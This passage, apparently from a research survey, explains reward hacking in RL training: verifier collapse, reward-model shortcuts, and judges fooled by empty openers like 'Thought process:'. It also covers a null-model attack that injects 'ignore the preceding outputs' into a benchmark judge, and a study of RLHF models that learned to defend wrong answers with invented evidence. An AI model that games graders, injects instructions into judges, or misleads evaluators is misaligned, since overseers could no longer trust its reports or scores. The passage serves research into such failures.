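Reporting would pay if the policy's precision rose above 50%, but a policy that has stopped reporting has no way to improve its reports. A widely used training method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) makes this easy to see. For each page, the policy produces a group of answers, say eight. The training program then calculates each answer's advantage,

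A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation,

and makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative one less probable.

If all eight answers to a page are "no typos found", each earns 1 point if the page is clean and 0 if it has a typo. In both cases the average equals each answer's reward, so every advantage is zero. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic graders, points out that a group whose answers all earn the same reward gives no gradient. The policy therefore gets no correction on the pages with typos, where its answer is wrong.

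| Chance that one answer reports the typo | Chance that none of eight answers does |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 43% |
| 1% | 92% |
| 0.1% | 99.2% |

At a 1% chance of reporting, one pass through the 10,000 pages would produce a correct report on only about 8 of the 100 typo pages. A single correct report among eight answers gets a large advantage of 2.65, which could end the stall, but a single false report on a clean page gets −2.65. For a policy with the detector's information, false reports outnumber correct ones by more than two to one, so the net effect is still to discourage reporting.

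Learning can also go wrong when the policy supplies its own labels. Some methods have no answer key and reward whichever answer is most common in the group. If only one answer correctly reported the typo on a page, it would be marked wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another run, the accuracy of the sampled answers fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. The method can still help on small sets of problems, and it raised one model's score on a mathematics competition from 12.9% to 40.2%.

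### A verifier that answered "False" to everything

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Critique to Verify*, saw this kind of collapse while training a grader by reinforcement learning. The grader reads a mathematics problem and a proposed solution, writes a critique, and ends with "True" or "False". It earns a reward when that verdict is right. About 75% of the training solutions were wrong, and the grader quickly shifted towards answering "False" for every solution. When Yang and colleagues resampled the data to contain equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, this shift no longer occurred, and both the reward and the quality of the verdicts rose gradually.

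Always answering "False" earns 0.75 points per solution on the unbalanced data, while a verifier that accepts 60% of the right solutions and 25% of the wrong ones earns 0.71. On balanced data, the same verifier earns 0.675 and the constant answer earns 0.5. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, any verifier that accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones beats a constant answer.

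The collapse happened when the common class was only three times as large as the rare one, compared with 99 times as large in the typo task. However, the evidence is a single training curve, and Yang and colleagues do not give the final share of "False" verdicts.

A collapsed verifier could be hard to notice in use. Yang and colleagues sample 16 solutions to each problem and weight each solution's vote by 0.15 plus the share of critiques that accept it. If every critique ended in "False", every vote would have a weight of 0.15, and the system would choose the most common answer. With their 7-billion-parameter models, choosing the most common answer solved 61.8% of the problems, and the working verifier raised this only to 63.0%.

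### When giving up costs nothing

How often a policy gives a stock answer is also affected by how that answer's reward compares with the reward for a failed attempt. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to disprove false mathematical statements, each made by removing one condition from a true theorem. The model had to supply an object that met the remaining conditions but broke the conclusion, and a short program checked it. The model could also answer "NONE", meaning that no counterexample exists, but this was always wrong because every training statement was false.

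After teaching the model to imitate worked examples, Zouak and colleagues trained it further with one of two rewards. The partial-credit reward gave points for each condition the object met, so a failed attempt could earn up to 0.35, while "NONE" earned −0.20. The all-or-nothing reward gave 1 point for breaking the conclusion, −1 for an unreadable answer, and 0 for "NONE" or any other failed attempt.

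| | After imitation only | Partial-credit reward | All-or-nothing reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid counterexamples to 201 false statements | 35% | 50% | 50% |
| "NONE" on the same statements | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| True theorems recognised as true, out of 347 | 0% | 34% | 65% |

Zouak and colleagues attribute the extra "NONE" answers to the fact that giving up and failing earn the same reward. The penalty for unreadable answers may have contributed, because "NONE" avoids it. The model did not collapse into always giving up, since a real attempt succeeded about half the time and so usually earned more reward. In the typo task, the stock reassurance earns more reward on average than trying, so the model is much more likely to end up giving it every time.

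"NONE" was also worth keeping because it is the right answer when a theorem is true. Before any of this training, the model recognised 27% of the true theorems. Imitation reduced this to zero because the model invented counterexamples to everything, whereas after training with the all-or-nothing reward it would still answer "NONE". If a designer punishes a stock answer heavily enough to eliminate it, the model may always claim to have found something.

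### How approval on some prompts spreads to others

A policy uses the same weights for every page, so rewarding "no typos found" on clean pages also makes it more likely on pages with typos. Li and colleagues studied this effect in a setting small enough to calculate every probability exactly. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 single-digit multiplications, with a checker that accepted the correct product and one wrong answer for each problem. They varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer, from one to all 64, while keeping the checker's total number of errors constant.

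Before reinforcement learning, about 13% of the answers the checker would accept were wrong. The table shows how that share changed during training.

| Training method | Each wrong answer accepted on one problem | Same wrong answer accepted on all 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Adam, lower learning rate | −10.4 points | +2.8 points |
| Adam, higher learning rate | −9.8 points | +60.0 points |
| GRPO, groups of eight | −10.3 points | +66.3 points |

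The 2.8-point rise is within the margin of error, but the two larger rises are clear. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the shared wrong answer replaced all other answers and accuracy fell to zero. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own copy of the network, the effect of sharing a wrong answer disappeared. The direction of the change was less consistent than the trend, because at the highest learning rates even wrong answers accepted on a single problem became more common.

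When the checker accepts an answer on one problem, the policy becomes more likely to give that answer on other problems, and a rejection makes it less likely to. Under simplifying assumptions, Li and colleagues show that the answer's probability rises overall when the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's average reward. This share is weighted by how often the policy gives the answer on each problem and how strongly the problems affect one another.

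In the typo task, the grader accepts "no typos found" on 99% of pages, while a policy that copies the detector has an average reward of 97.9%. Because the stock answer is accepted more often than that average, training pushes its probability up, even on the typo pages where the grader rejects it. The push would reverse only if the policy were right on more than 99% of pages. The stock answer is usually true, unlike the wrong products in the experiment, but the mechanism depends only on the rewards. The formula leaves out other effects of similar size, so it gives only a tendency.

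Li and colleagues also compared two ways of repairing a checker, each of which removed the same number of errors. Removing the wrong answer that all the problems shared led to 98.7% accuracy after training, while removing scattered errors led to 90.9%. At a higher learning rate, the gap was 38 points. The two repairs would have looked equally good if judged only by the checker's error count.

### One reply that beat the leading chatbots

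A stock answer can win even if it is never right. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built "null models" that return the same text whatever the user asks. They tested these models on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a GPT-4 judge compares each reply with a reference model's. The first replies they tried praised their own accuracy and completeness, and the judge preferred them less than 1% of the time.

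The successful reply imitated the layout of the judge's instructions. It contained an instruction to ignore the preceding outputs, followed by a fake task, "Output nothing", with two empty answers. The judge apparently mistook this comparison for the real one. The judge tended to choose the first of two identical answers, and the reply put the null model's label there. This reply had a win rate of 76.8% after the benchmark's correction for length. Adding a nonsense string found by automated search raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified model at the time.

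The search used a different, public set of instructions, so the reply did not depend on knowing the benchmark's questions. The reply also beat the best verified scores on two similar benchmarks, with 83.0 against 82.6 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 against 8.96 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Rewording the judge's instructions did not stop a version of the attack on a smaller judge, and a filter for improbable text did not reliably catch the original attack.

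The judge was a GPT-4 model from late 2023, and it is unknown whether a null model could still win with the judges of late 2026. The reply is less of a danger in training than in a contest, because training can reinforce only the answers a policy produces, and a policy is very unlikely to produce that long, peculiar text by chance.

### Short openers that fool judges

Policies often produce phrases like "Thought process:". When one of their training runs collapsed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues discovered that a judge can accept such phrases as correct answers (*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025). The policy was being trained to answer questions, and the language model Qwen2.5-72B judged whether each answer matched a reference answer. The policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and contained only openers such as "Solution", but the judge kept accepting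 them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of the outputs eventually became "Thought Process:".

Zhao and colleagues then tested ten such replies, including a colon and a blank space, on five sets of questions. None of the replies contains an answer, so a judge should reject them all.

| Judge | Average share accepted | Highest share for one reply on one set |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% |
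| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Zhao and colleagues' retrained 7B judge | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Larger judges were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen2.5 models, those with 7 to 14 billion parameters combined good judgement with fairly few false acceptances, while the 32- and 72-billion versions made more. Hiding the question from the 72-billion version reduced its false acceptance rate on school arithmetic from 87.6% to zero. A capable judge may solve the question itself, find that its solution matches the reference, and credit the empty reply with that solution.

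Zhao and colleagues retrained the judges on 160,000 ordinary examples plus 20,000 opening sentences labeled "NO". The retrained judges also rejected openers that were not among those sentences, and they still agreed well with human graders on ordinary answers. But Zhao and colleagues tested them only on fixed sets of replies, and a policy in training can search for new ones.

Later work suggests that the weakness extends beyond a few phrases. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which five of ten training runs on mathematics problems collapsed after the policy found replies, most of them empty, that fooled the judge. Retraining the judge on known examples prevented the collapses, but a new search found strings that the retrained judges still accepted 9% to 31% of the time. The judges in Zhao and colleagues' table date from 2025 or earlier, so their figures don't show how the latest models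 perform.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is also a poor guide to how well it will work in training. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small verifier to recognise correct mathematical answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Its recall on these cases rose from 49% to 62%, and its precision also improved. But the policy trained with the fine-tuned verifier learned to exploit it, so its best average score was 55.6%, compared with 57.3% for the policy trained with the original verifier. Empty or garbled text easily fooled the verifiers that wrote out their reasoning, while those that gave a verdict directly were much more robust.

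### Why a grader that approves everything teaches nothing

In the extreme case, a grader accepts every answer, so all the rewards in a group are equal and the advantages are zero from the first step, even if the policy's answers vary. More generally, a grader's Youden's index J is the share of correct answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for a grader that accepts everything. If a grader accepts a share f of wrong answers at random, a wrong answer gets an average reward of f and a correct one gets f + J. Subtracting the group average removes f, so J alone sets the strength of the training signal.

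*Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses training with random grading errors and finds that these errors mostly slow the policy down when J is positive. When J is zero or negative, more computing power does not help, and training makes the policy worse when J is negative.

A grader that decides at random also has a J of zero, but its rewards differ within a group, so the policy still changes. Gupta and Joshi report that random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers disagree about the cause, but one suggestion is that the Qwen model had already been trained on the benchmark's problems. A grader that approves everything cannot produce this effect, because its rewards never differ within a group.

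An average J can also hide the errors that matter. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pages contain a typo, and a grader accepts "no typos found" on every page and rejects every claimed typo. If we show it one right and one wrong verdict for each page, it accepts 9,900 of the right verdicts and 100 of the wrong ones, so its J is 0.98. On the 100 pages with typos, however, it rejects every right verdict and accepts every wrong one, so its J is −1. The analysis of random errors would predict fast learning, but a policy trained on this grader would learn never to report a typo.

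A policy can exploit an error like this because it can learn to produce the error's trigger. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python", and the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, versus 85.6% with a correct checker. When a similar trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it.

Graders with many errors do not always cause a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that, in training on programming tasks whose tests accepted some wrong programs, the share of wrong programs among the rewarded ones did not grow. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs, and these were concentrated in particular tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that the errors did not spread because each test suite had different gaps, so no single wrong program could pass them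 all. They have not tested this explanation on the programming tasks.

### What the training record can reveal

Rising reward does not reveal any of this. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that a complete record of training, including every answer, reward and gradient, cannot in general show whether a grader has accepted wrong answers. For example, the grader that accepts "no typos found" on every page would give the same rewards, and so produce the same record, whether 100 of the pages contained typos or none did. Moya and colleagues conclude that detecting such errors requires some independent information about which answers are correct.

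Zhao and colleagues could see that their run had failed, because "Solution" is obviously not a solution to a mathematics problem. "No typos found" is harder to recognise as a failure. If 1% of pages contain typos, a good proofreader would give the same answer on the other 99%. Someone has to read the pages to check, and a small sample may not be enough. A random sample of 100 pages has about a 37% chance of containing no typos, and a policy that never looks for them would then get a perfect score.

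## Shortcut features found in real reward models

A tester can look for shortcuts in a reward model before any policy has exploited them. The method is to take an answer, change one surface feature, keep the content the same and compare the two scores. *SteerRM* (2026) defines the effect of Markdown, the simple markup that produces bold text and lists, as

Δ(x) = r(x, y_md) − r(x, y_plain),

where y_md and y_plain are the same answer to prompt x with and without the markup. If the formatting doesn't help the reader, Δ should be close to zero. Score scales differ between reward models, so researchers often report a win rate instead, which is the share of pairs in which the answer with the feature scores higher. A reward model that ignores the feature should have a win rate of about 50%.

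Long or list-filled answers may score highly because they are better, so the correlation alone doesn't show that a reward model has learned a shortcut. Researchers can instead edit an answer to add a feature such as jargon and see whether the score changes, but a language model making that edit will probably change other things too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, therefore rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to remove it. They compare the two rewritten versions, so any side effect of rewriting should appear in both.

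A win rate measures how consistent a bias is, but not how large. Adding either 0.01 or 10 to the score of every answer with bold text would produce a 100% win rate against otherwise identical answers without it. To find out whether a bias matters, a tester also has to check whether it can make a wrong answer beat a right one.

### Five reward models and five biases

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) mostly tests for biases in this stricter way. It covers four recent reward models, all near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark, and an older one called DeBERTa.

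The test for length bias compared correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, first at similar lengths (171 and 184 words on average), and then with the correct solution padded to an average of 477 words. The test for overconfidence put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer and left the wrong answer unhedged. In the test for sycophancy, the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that the reward model got right without the suggestion.

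| Reward model | Correct solution preferred, normal length | Correct solution preferred, padded | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | Sides with the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58% |
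| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 31% |

DeBERTa could not tell right solutions from wrong ones at normal length, but it strongly preferred long ones. The four newer models had the opposite bias and often chose a wrong solution over a long correct one. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data that developers had curated to remove the preference for length. A fairly small language model wrote the padded versions and may have made the explanations worse, which could explain part of the newer models' result.

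The newer models' scores still tend to rise with length on the ordinary answers in RewardBench 2, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.47. On their own, these correlations would suggest that the models favour long answers.

The preference for confidence was even more consistent. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, Skywork-Llama-8B gave wrong answers a higher score without the hedge more than 99% of the time. A reward model like this would probably also score "no typos found" above "I found no typos, but I may have missed some", and so teach a policy to sound certain whether or not it had checked the page.

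Answer order affected the scores too. Fein and colleagues listed the possible answers in the question and moved the correct one from first to last, without changing the answers to be scored. On mathematics questions, this changed DeBERTa's accuracy by 37 points and Skywork-Llama-8B's by 24. DeBERTa favoured the last option, while the other models favoured the first. The effect was usually much smaller in other subjects.

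The test for model-specific style measured how probable an answer is under a given language model, compared with other language models. The average absolute correlation between rewards and this measure was only about 0.1, but every reward model had absolute correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 with some language models. Squaring the larger correlations suggests that style accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how the reward model ranks answers. Unlike the other four tests, this one did not hold content fixed, so some of the correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

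### What a simple correction removed

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove each bias without retraining. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, h, and calculates the score from that list. They averaged h over padded solutions and over concise ones, subtracted one average from the other, and scaled the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that represents length inside the model. The correction replaces h with

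h − (p·h)p,

which removes whatever part of h lies along that direction. The table averages the size of each bias over the five models, before and after the correction.

| Bias | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Accuracy gap between normal and padded solutions | 18.5 points | 3.8 points |
| Overconfidence | Accuracy gap between plain and hedged correct answers | 22.6 points | 1.6 points |
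| Answer order | Accuracy gap between first and last place | 10.7 points | 7.8 points |

Fein and colleagues count length, overconfidence and answer order as biases that a simple correction can handle. The averages are much weaker evidence of this for answer order than for the other two, because nearly three-quarters of the improvement on answer order came from DeBERTa alone.

Removing the bias against hedging also revealed that the reward models already contained information about when their rankings were correct. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Skywork-Llama-8B originally preferred the unhedged answer almost every time, whether it had ranked the answers to that question correctly (99.7%) or not (98.6%). After the correction, it preferred the unhedged answer 65.4% of the time when its ranking was correct and 33.7% of the time when it was not.

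The correction can also remove useful information. In a related test, the answers ended with a statement of low, medium or high confidence. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the full correction raised the correlation between the confidence it preferred and its correctness from 0.18 to 0.39. But for Skywork-Llama-8B, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, although a half-strength correction did no harm.

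When Fein and colleagues applied the correction to sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other losses. Users are often right, so agreement with the user is partly a sign of a good answer, and the model doesn't represent agreement and correctness separately enough for one subtraction to remove only the first. They grouped model-specific style with sycophancy. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that successfully suppressing one bias can still push a policy towards others that correlate with it.

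Applying the corrections for length, overconfidence and answer order together barely changed average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which went from 70.1% to 69.3%. But the benchmark is an imperfect test of the corrections, because surface features partly predict its preferred answers. For example, *UNMASK* (2026) found that an apologetic refusal perfectly predicted the preferred answer in the benchmark's safety questions. In a better test, the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new mathematics problems. The share of correct picks rose slightly with the length correction, from 62.1% to 62.8%.

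### A format that gave away the right answer

In the original RewardBench, formatting was an even clearer sign of which mathematics solutions were correct. Every correct solution had its final answer in a box, made with the typesetting language LaTeX, while every wrong solution had it under the heading "# Answer". *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) swapped the two formats without changing the mathematics, and ranking accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

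The box is a shortcut, like the printer's ornament on the typo pages. But 73% is still well above chance, so the reward models weren't relying on the box alone. The test can't show where they learned to favour the box.

The swap was one of 28 changes that Wu and colleagues applied to the benchmark, all meant to preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. They tested ten leading reward models. Some changes were designed to mislead the models, such as adding the comment "# bad" after each line of correct code and "# good" after each line of wrong code. Others imitated ordinary noise, such as paraphrases and typos. Accuracy fell below 50% in many cases, mostly on the misleading changes, but the ordinary ones also caused large drops. Of the seven reward models that output a score directly, the one with the highest original accuracy lost first place under 18 of the 28 changes.

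To make a reward model less sensitive to wording, Wu and colleagues trained one to give an answer y and its paraphrase ỹ similar scores. Their training data had a numerical quality score s for each answer, and they minimised the average of

(r(x, y) − s)² + α(r(x, y) − r(x, ỹ))².

The first term rewards matching the human score, and the second penalises any difference between the answer and its paraphrase. Setting α to 10 gives the second term a lot of weight. The table shows accuracy on the original benchmark and on the altered versions.

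| Type of question | Original, standard training | Original, paraphrase training | Altered, standard training | Altered, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Harder chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Mathematics and code | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Paraphrase training reduced the drop in accuracy from original to altered questions in all four categories, even though most of the alterations were not paraphrases. It also lowered accuracy on the original questions, and in the safety category it lowered accuracy on the altered ones too. Simply adding the paraphrases as extra training examples reduced the drops less. Wu and colleagues also used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers, either as the final output or as training data. The results from paraphrase training won up to 59%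 of comparisons judged by a language model.

Training on paraphrases would not remove a reward model's bonus for a stock reassurance such as "no typos found". The model would learn to give "this page is free of errors" the same score, but both answers could keep the bonus. A tester can't detect the bonus by rewording the answer either. The tester would have to change the page, for example by inserting "recieve" on line 14, and check whether "no typos found" now scores below an answer that reports the misspelling.

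### Bold text, lists and emojis

Researchers can compare a reward model's formatting biases with its training labels. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) had several reward models and judges choose between answers with a given formatting feature and the same answers with it removed, using 200 pairs for each feature. GPT-4 Turbo favoured all six features in the table below, with win rates from 76% for lists to 90% for bold text.

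The table concerns FsfairX, a standard reward model trained on pairs. Its training data consists of about 700,000 comparisons, pooled from many sources.

| Feature | Share of preferred training answers | Share of rejected training answers | FsfairX's win rate for the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.40% | 1.74% | 95.5% |
| List | 14.99% | 10.77% | 68.5% |
| Link | 2.15% | 1.89% | 64.5% |
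| Affirmative tone | 5.58% | 5.19% | 59.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.41% | 15.93% | 28.5% |
| Emoji | 0.49% | 0.61% | 15.0% |

The reward model scores answers higher for all four features that are more common in preferred answers, and lower for the two that are more common in rejected ones. These biases therefore seem to reflect the labels accurately. They don't show that the labellers cared about formatting, because the labellers may have preferred those answers for other reasons.

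A small amount of biased data can make a reward model favor lists or bold text. Zhang and colleagues started with about 71,600 comparisons, removed those containing lists, and trained a reward model that was almost neutral about lists, giving responses with them a win rate of 51%. Adding biased pairs equal to just 0.7% of the data, or about 500 pairs, raised the win rate to 77.5%. A similar addition for bold text raised its win rate from 57.5% to 88%. However, the filtering had removed any evidence against the bias, so those few hundred pairs were nearly all the evidence the model had about the feature.

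Removing some biases can leave others unchanged or make them worse. Another group had retrained FsfairX on data designed to counter several known biases. The new version's win rate for bold text fell to 77.5%, but its win rate for lists rose from 68.5% to 84%.

### Copying the labellers or misreading them

A reward model may favour lists because people like lists, or because people like well-organised answers, which often contain lists. The model matches the labellers' preference in the first case, but in the second it rewards a feature that only correlates with what they prefer. Researchers can tell which is happening by showing people the same edited pairs.

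Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for five features, with 100 pairs per feature and three people judging each pair. They compared the majority choices with those of four reward models trained on a popular public dataset and with those of three language models acting as judges.

The reward models mostly reproduced a human preference for lists, and their choices differed from people's on only about 15% of the pairs. In a sample of the training data, when only one of the two answers had a list, labellers chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models chose the structured version in 89.5% of the edited pairs, but this may not mean that they exaggerated the labellers' preference. A reward bonus of ln(0.655/0.345), or about 0.64, for lists would match the labellers' 65.5% exactly, and it would still give the list the higher score every time the two answers were otherwise equal.

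The reward models learned to favour jargon even when it added nothing. Labellers had chosen the answer with more technical language slightly more often, 54.4% of the time, perhaps because knowledgeable answers tend to contain it. But when the jargon added nothing, the models disagreed with people on more than half the pairs, which is worse than chance. The same was true of vague answers that made many general claims.

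People preferred flattering answers about 50% of the time. The reward models preferred them about as often, but the language model judges preferred them 75% to 85% of the time. Averaged over all five features, the presence of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and at +0.36 with those of a strong reward model.

Fein and colleagues didn't show their edited answers to people, so their biases are harder to classify:

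- **Length:** The newer models' dislike of padding doesn't come from ordinary votes. On the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues found that preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160. It is more likely to come from the developers' attempts to counter that preference.
- **Overconfidence:** Labellers may have taught this bias, since earlier studies found that people approve flawed answers that sound assertive. But labellers who knew the right answer would presumably choose it even with a hedge, so rejecting it for a confident wrong answer misreads them.
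- **Sycophancy:** Labellers may like agreement in general, but it is unlikely that they want a reward model to endorse an answer it can recognise as wrong.
- **Answer order:** It is hard to see what preference of the labellers this could reflect, since the answers themselves don't change.
- **Model-specific style:** This may come from quirks of the training data. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) found that reward models can memorise idiosyncrasies of the model that wrote an answer, and even information about the person who rated it.

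Researchers can also test for shortcuts using real votes, without rewriting any answers. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects 1,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people rejected the answer that was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that rewards only length and formatting will get these pairs wrong.

### Small edits that reverse a preference

The tests so far look for a feature that someone has already thought of. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* instead searches for rewordings that switch which of two answers a particular reward model prefers. It calculates which words affect the score most, has GPT-4o replace them with synonyms, and repeats this until the preference switches. This shows that such rewordings exist, but because the search is targeted, it is weak evidence of how often ordinary rewording would have the same effect.

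A simpler attack adds a sentence to each answer. In one example, the reward model correctly preferred 2 August 1776 to 4 July as the date the Declaration of Independence was signed. It switched to the wrong date after the researchers added a warning to the right answer and "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the wrong one. A reward model that can tell which date is right shouldn't be swayed by a added sentence calling an answer helpful and safe. The warning is a less neutral edit than a change of format, though, because saying that an answer may be misleading gives the reader a reason to doubt it.

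The same work uses a sparse autoencoder to trace these reversals to features inside the reward model. The autoencoder is a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a few active features out of thousands, many of which people can interpret. Edited answers that reversed a preference activated an unusual set of features. Suppressing those features, or training a small correction based on all the features, greatly reduced the number of wrong preferences. Both methods need examples of edited answers, so they may not work against a kind of edit that nobody has tried.

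### "Thank you. No problem!"

*Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, an earlier informal study by Riggs, used sparse autoencoders to find odd preferences in a reward model. The model had about 7 billion parameters and was trained on Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences. One group of features became active when "No problem!" followed "Thank you". Adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the correct answer "France's capital is Paris" raised the answer's score substantially, although the user had not thanked anyone.

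Riggs then switched off four of these features to see whether they caused the increase. This removed much of the increase in the altered answer's score, but not all of it. With the wording "The capital of France is Paris", it removed the whole increase. Unrelated answers kept their scores, as expected if the features respond only to the added phrase.

The "Thank you" result rests on only one question and two wordings of its answer. Riggs looked for features in only 2,000 of about 155,000 training pairs, those with the largest score differences, and every test prompt was short. A similar trick, telling the user "You're right. I'm wrong", raised the score on four questions, and switching off three features removed only part of that increase.

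The model also penalised web addresses and the phrase "I don't know". A reader of the post counted both in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the preferred one in 199. A reward model that scored those pairs only on whether an answer contained a web address would fit them best with a penalty of ln(940/199), or about 1.6. For "I don't know", the counts were 230 and 165, so the same calculation gives a penalty of only about 0.3.

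The penalty for web addresses therefore matches the labels, though people may have rejected those answers because the addresses were invented. The bonus for "Thank you. No problem!" probably has a different origin. Riggs believed, but had not checked, that no answer in the training data contained the whole exchange, and that the assistant said "No problem!" only after the user had said thank you. If so, the labellers had never judged a case like it, and the bonus came from neither their judgements nor a misinterpretation of them.

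### Goblins in a released product

Similar biases have affected widely used products. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why the company's models kept mentioning goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI later noticed that an optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

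To find the cause, OpenAI compared answers to the same training task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets examined. The answers could also differ in other ways, so the ones with those words may have been more playful, which the reward was meant to encourage. Even so, the reward favoured answers containing specific words that nobody had intended to encourage.

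Mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy instructions, even though training had rewarded the habit only with those instructions. OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

### A reward model that never saw the story

In all these cases, the reward model could have used something better than the surface feature. This may not be true of a well-known result about models misleading people.

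In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. For each question, the model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. People had three minutes to judge the choice, with the story in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program. They approved the models' outputs more often after training, but the outputs were hardly more correct.

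| Task and grader used in training | Rise in human approval | Wrong outputs people accepted, before training | Wrong outputs people accepted, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Stories, reward model for this task | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Wen and colleagues found that the models had learned to defend wrong answers with invented or selective evidence. The researchers described this as an unintended result of standard RLHF.

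Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They read the code for the story task and found that the reward models scored each argument without being given the story. The policy was given only the beginning, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the policy chose the same letter about 98% of the time and was learning only to argue for that answer.

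They then gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. In another run, they kept the new model and prompts but withheld the story again. Accuracy stayed close to chance, so the improvement depended on the story. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so withholding the story wasn't enough to reproduce the original pattern. This conflicts with their summary, where they attribute the reward hacking entirely to the missing information.

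The rerun covered only one of the three settings, and Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that this experiment doesn't show how strong the incentive is in ordinary RLHF.

In a reply included in another version of the critique, the original authors say the story was left out by design. People with limited time can't check a long text for every answer, they argue, so a reward model without the text imitates realistic, flawed supervision. They also say that earlier research withheld the text from judges, that shortening inputs is common when computing power is limited, and that they never prompted the model to deceive or explicitly rewarded it for doing so. The critics respond that the paper didn't mention these choices, and that judges in the earlier research had other help, such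 as a tool that verified quotations.

The critique does not overturn the finding that people who had the story accepted more wrong answers after training. But the story experiments can't show that a reward model scores persuasive arguments higher than correct ones, because the reward model they used couldn't identify the correct ones.

The same would happen if the publisher's reward model received the typo reports without the pages. It could not check whether "recieve" was really on line 14, so the best it could do would be to give "no typos found" a fixed bonus. Changing the training method would not help until someone supplied the pages. If the bonus remained after that, the reward model would be using a shortcut instead of information it had.

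Fein and colleagues' sycophancy test meets this stricter standard because it includes only questions that the reward model could already answer. Wen and colleagues' programming experiment is a less clear case, because its grader ran two simple tests that gave some indication of whether a program worked but missed many of the errors.

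## Ways to make the learner do the intended task

The simplest remedies change how often the rare event appears in training. Others add new examples of it, penalise the shortcut directly, or change what the grader rewards.

### Resampling and reweighting

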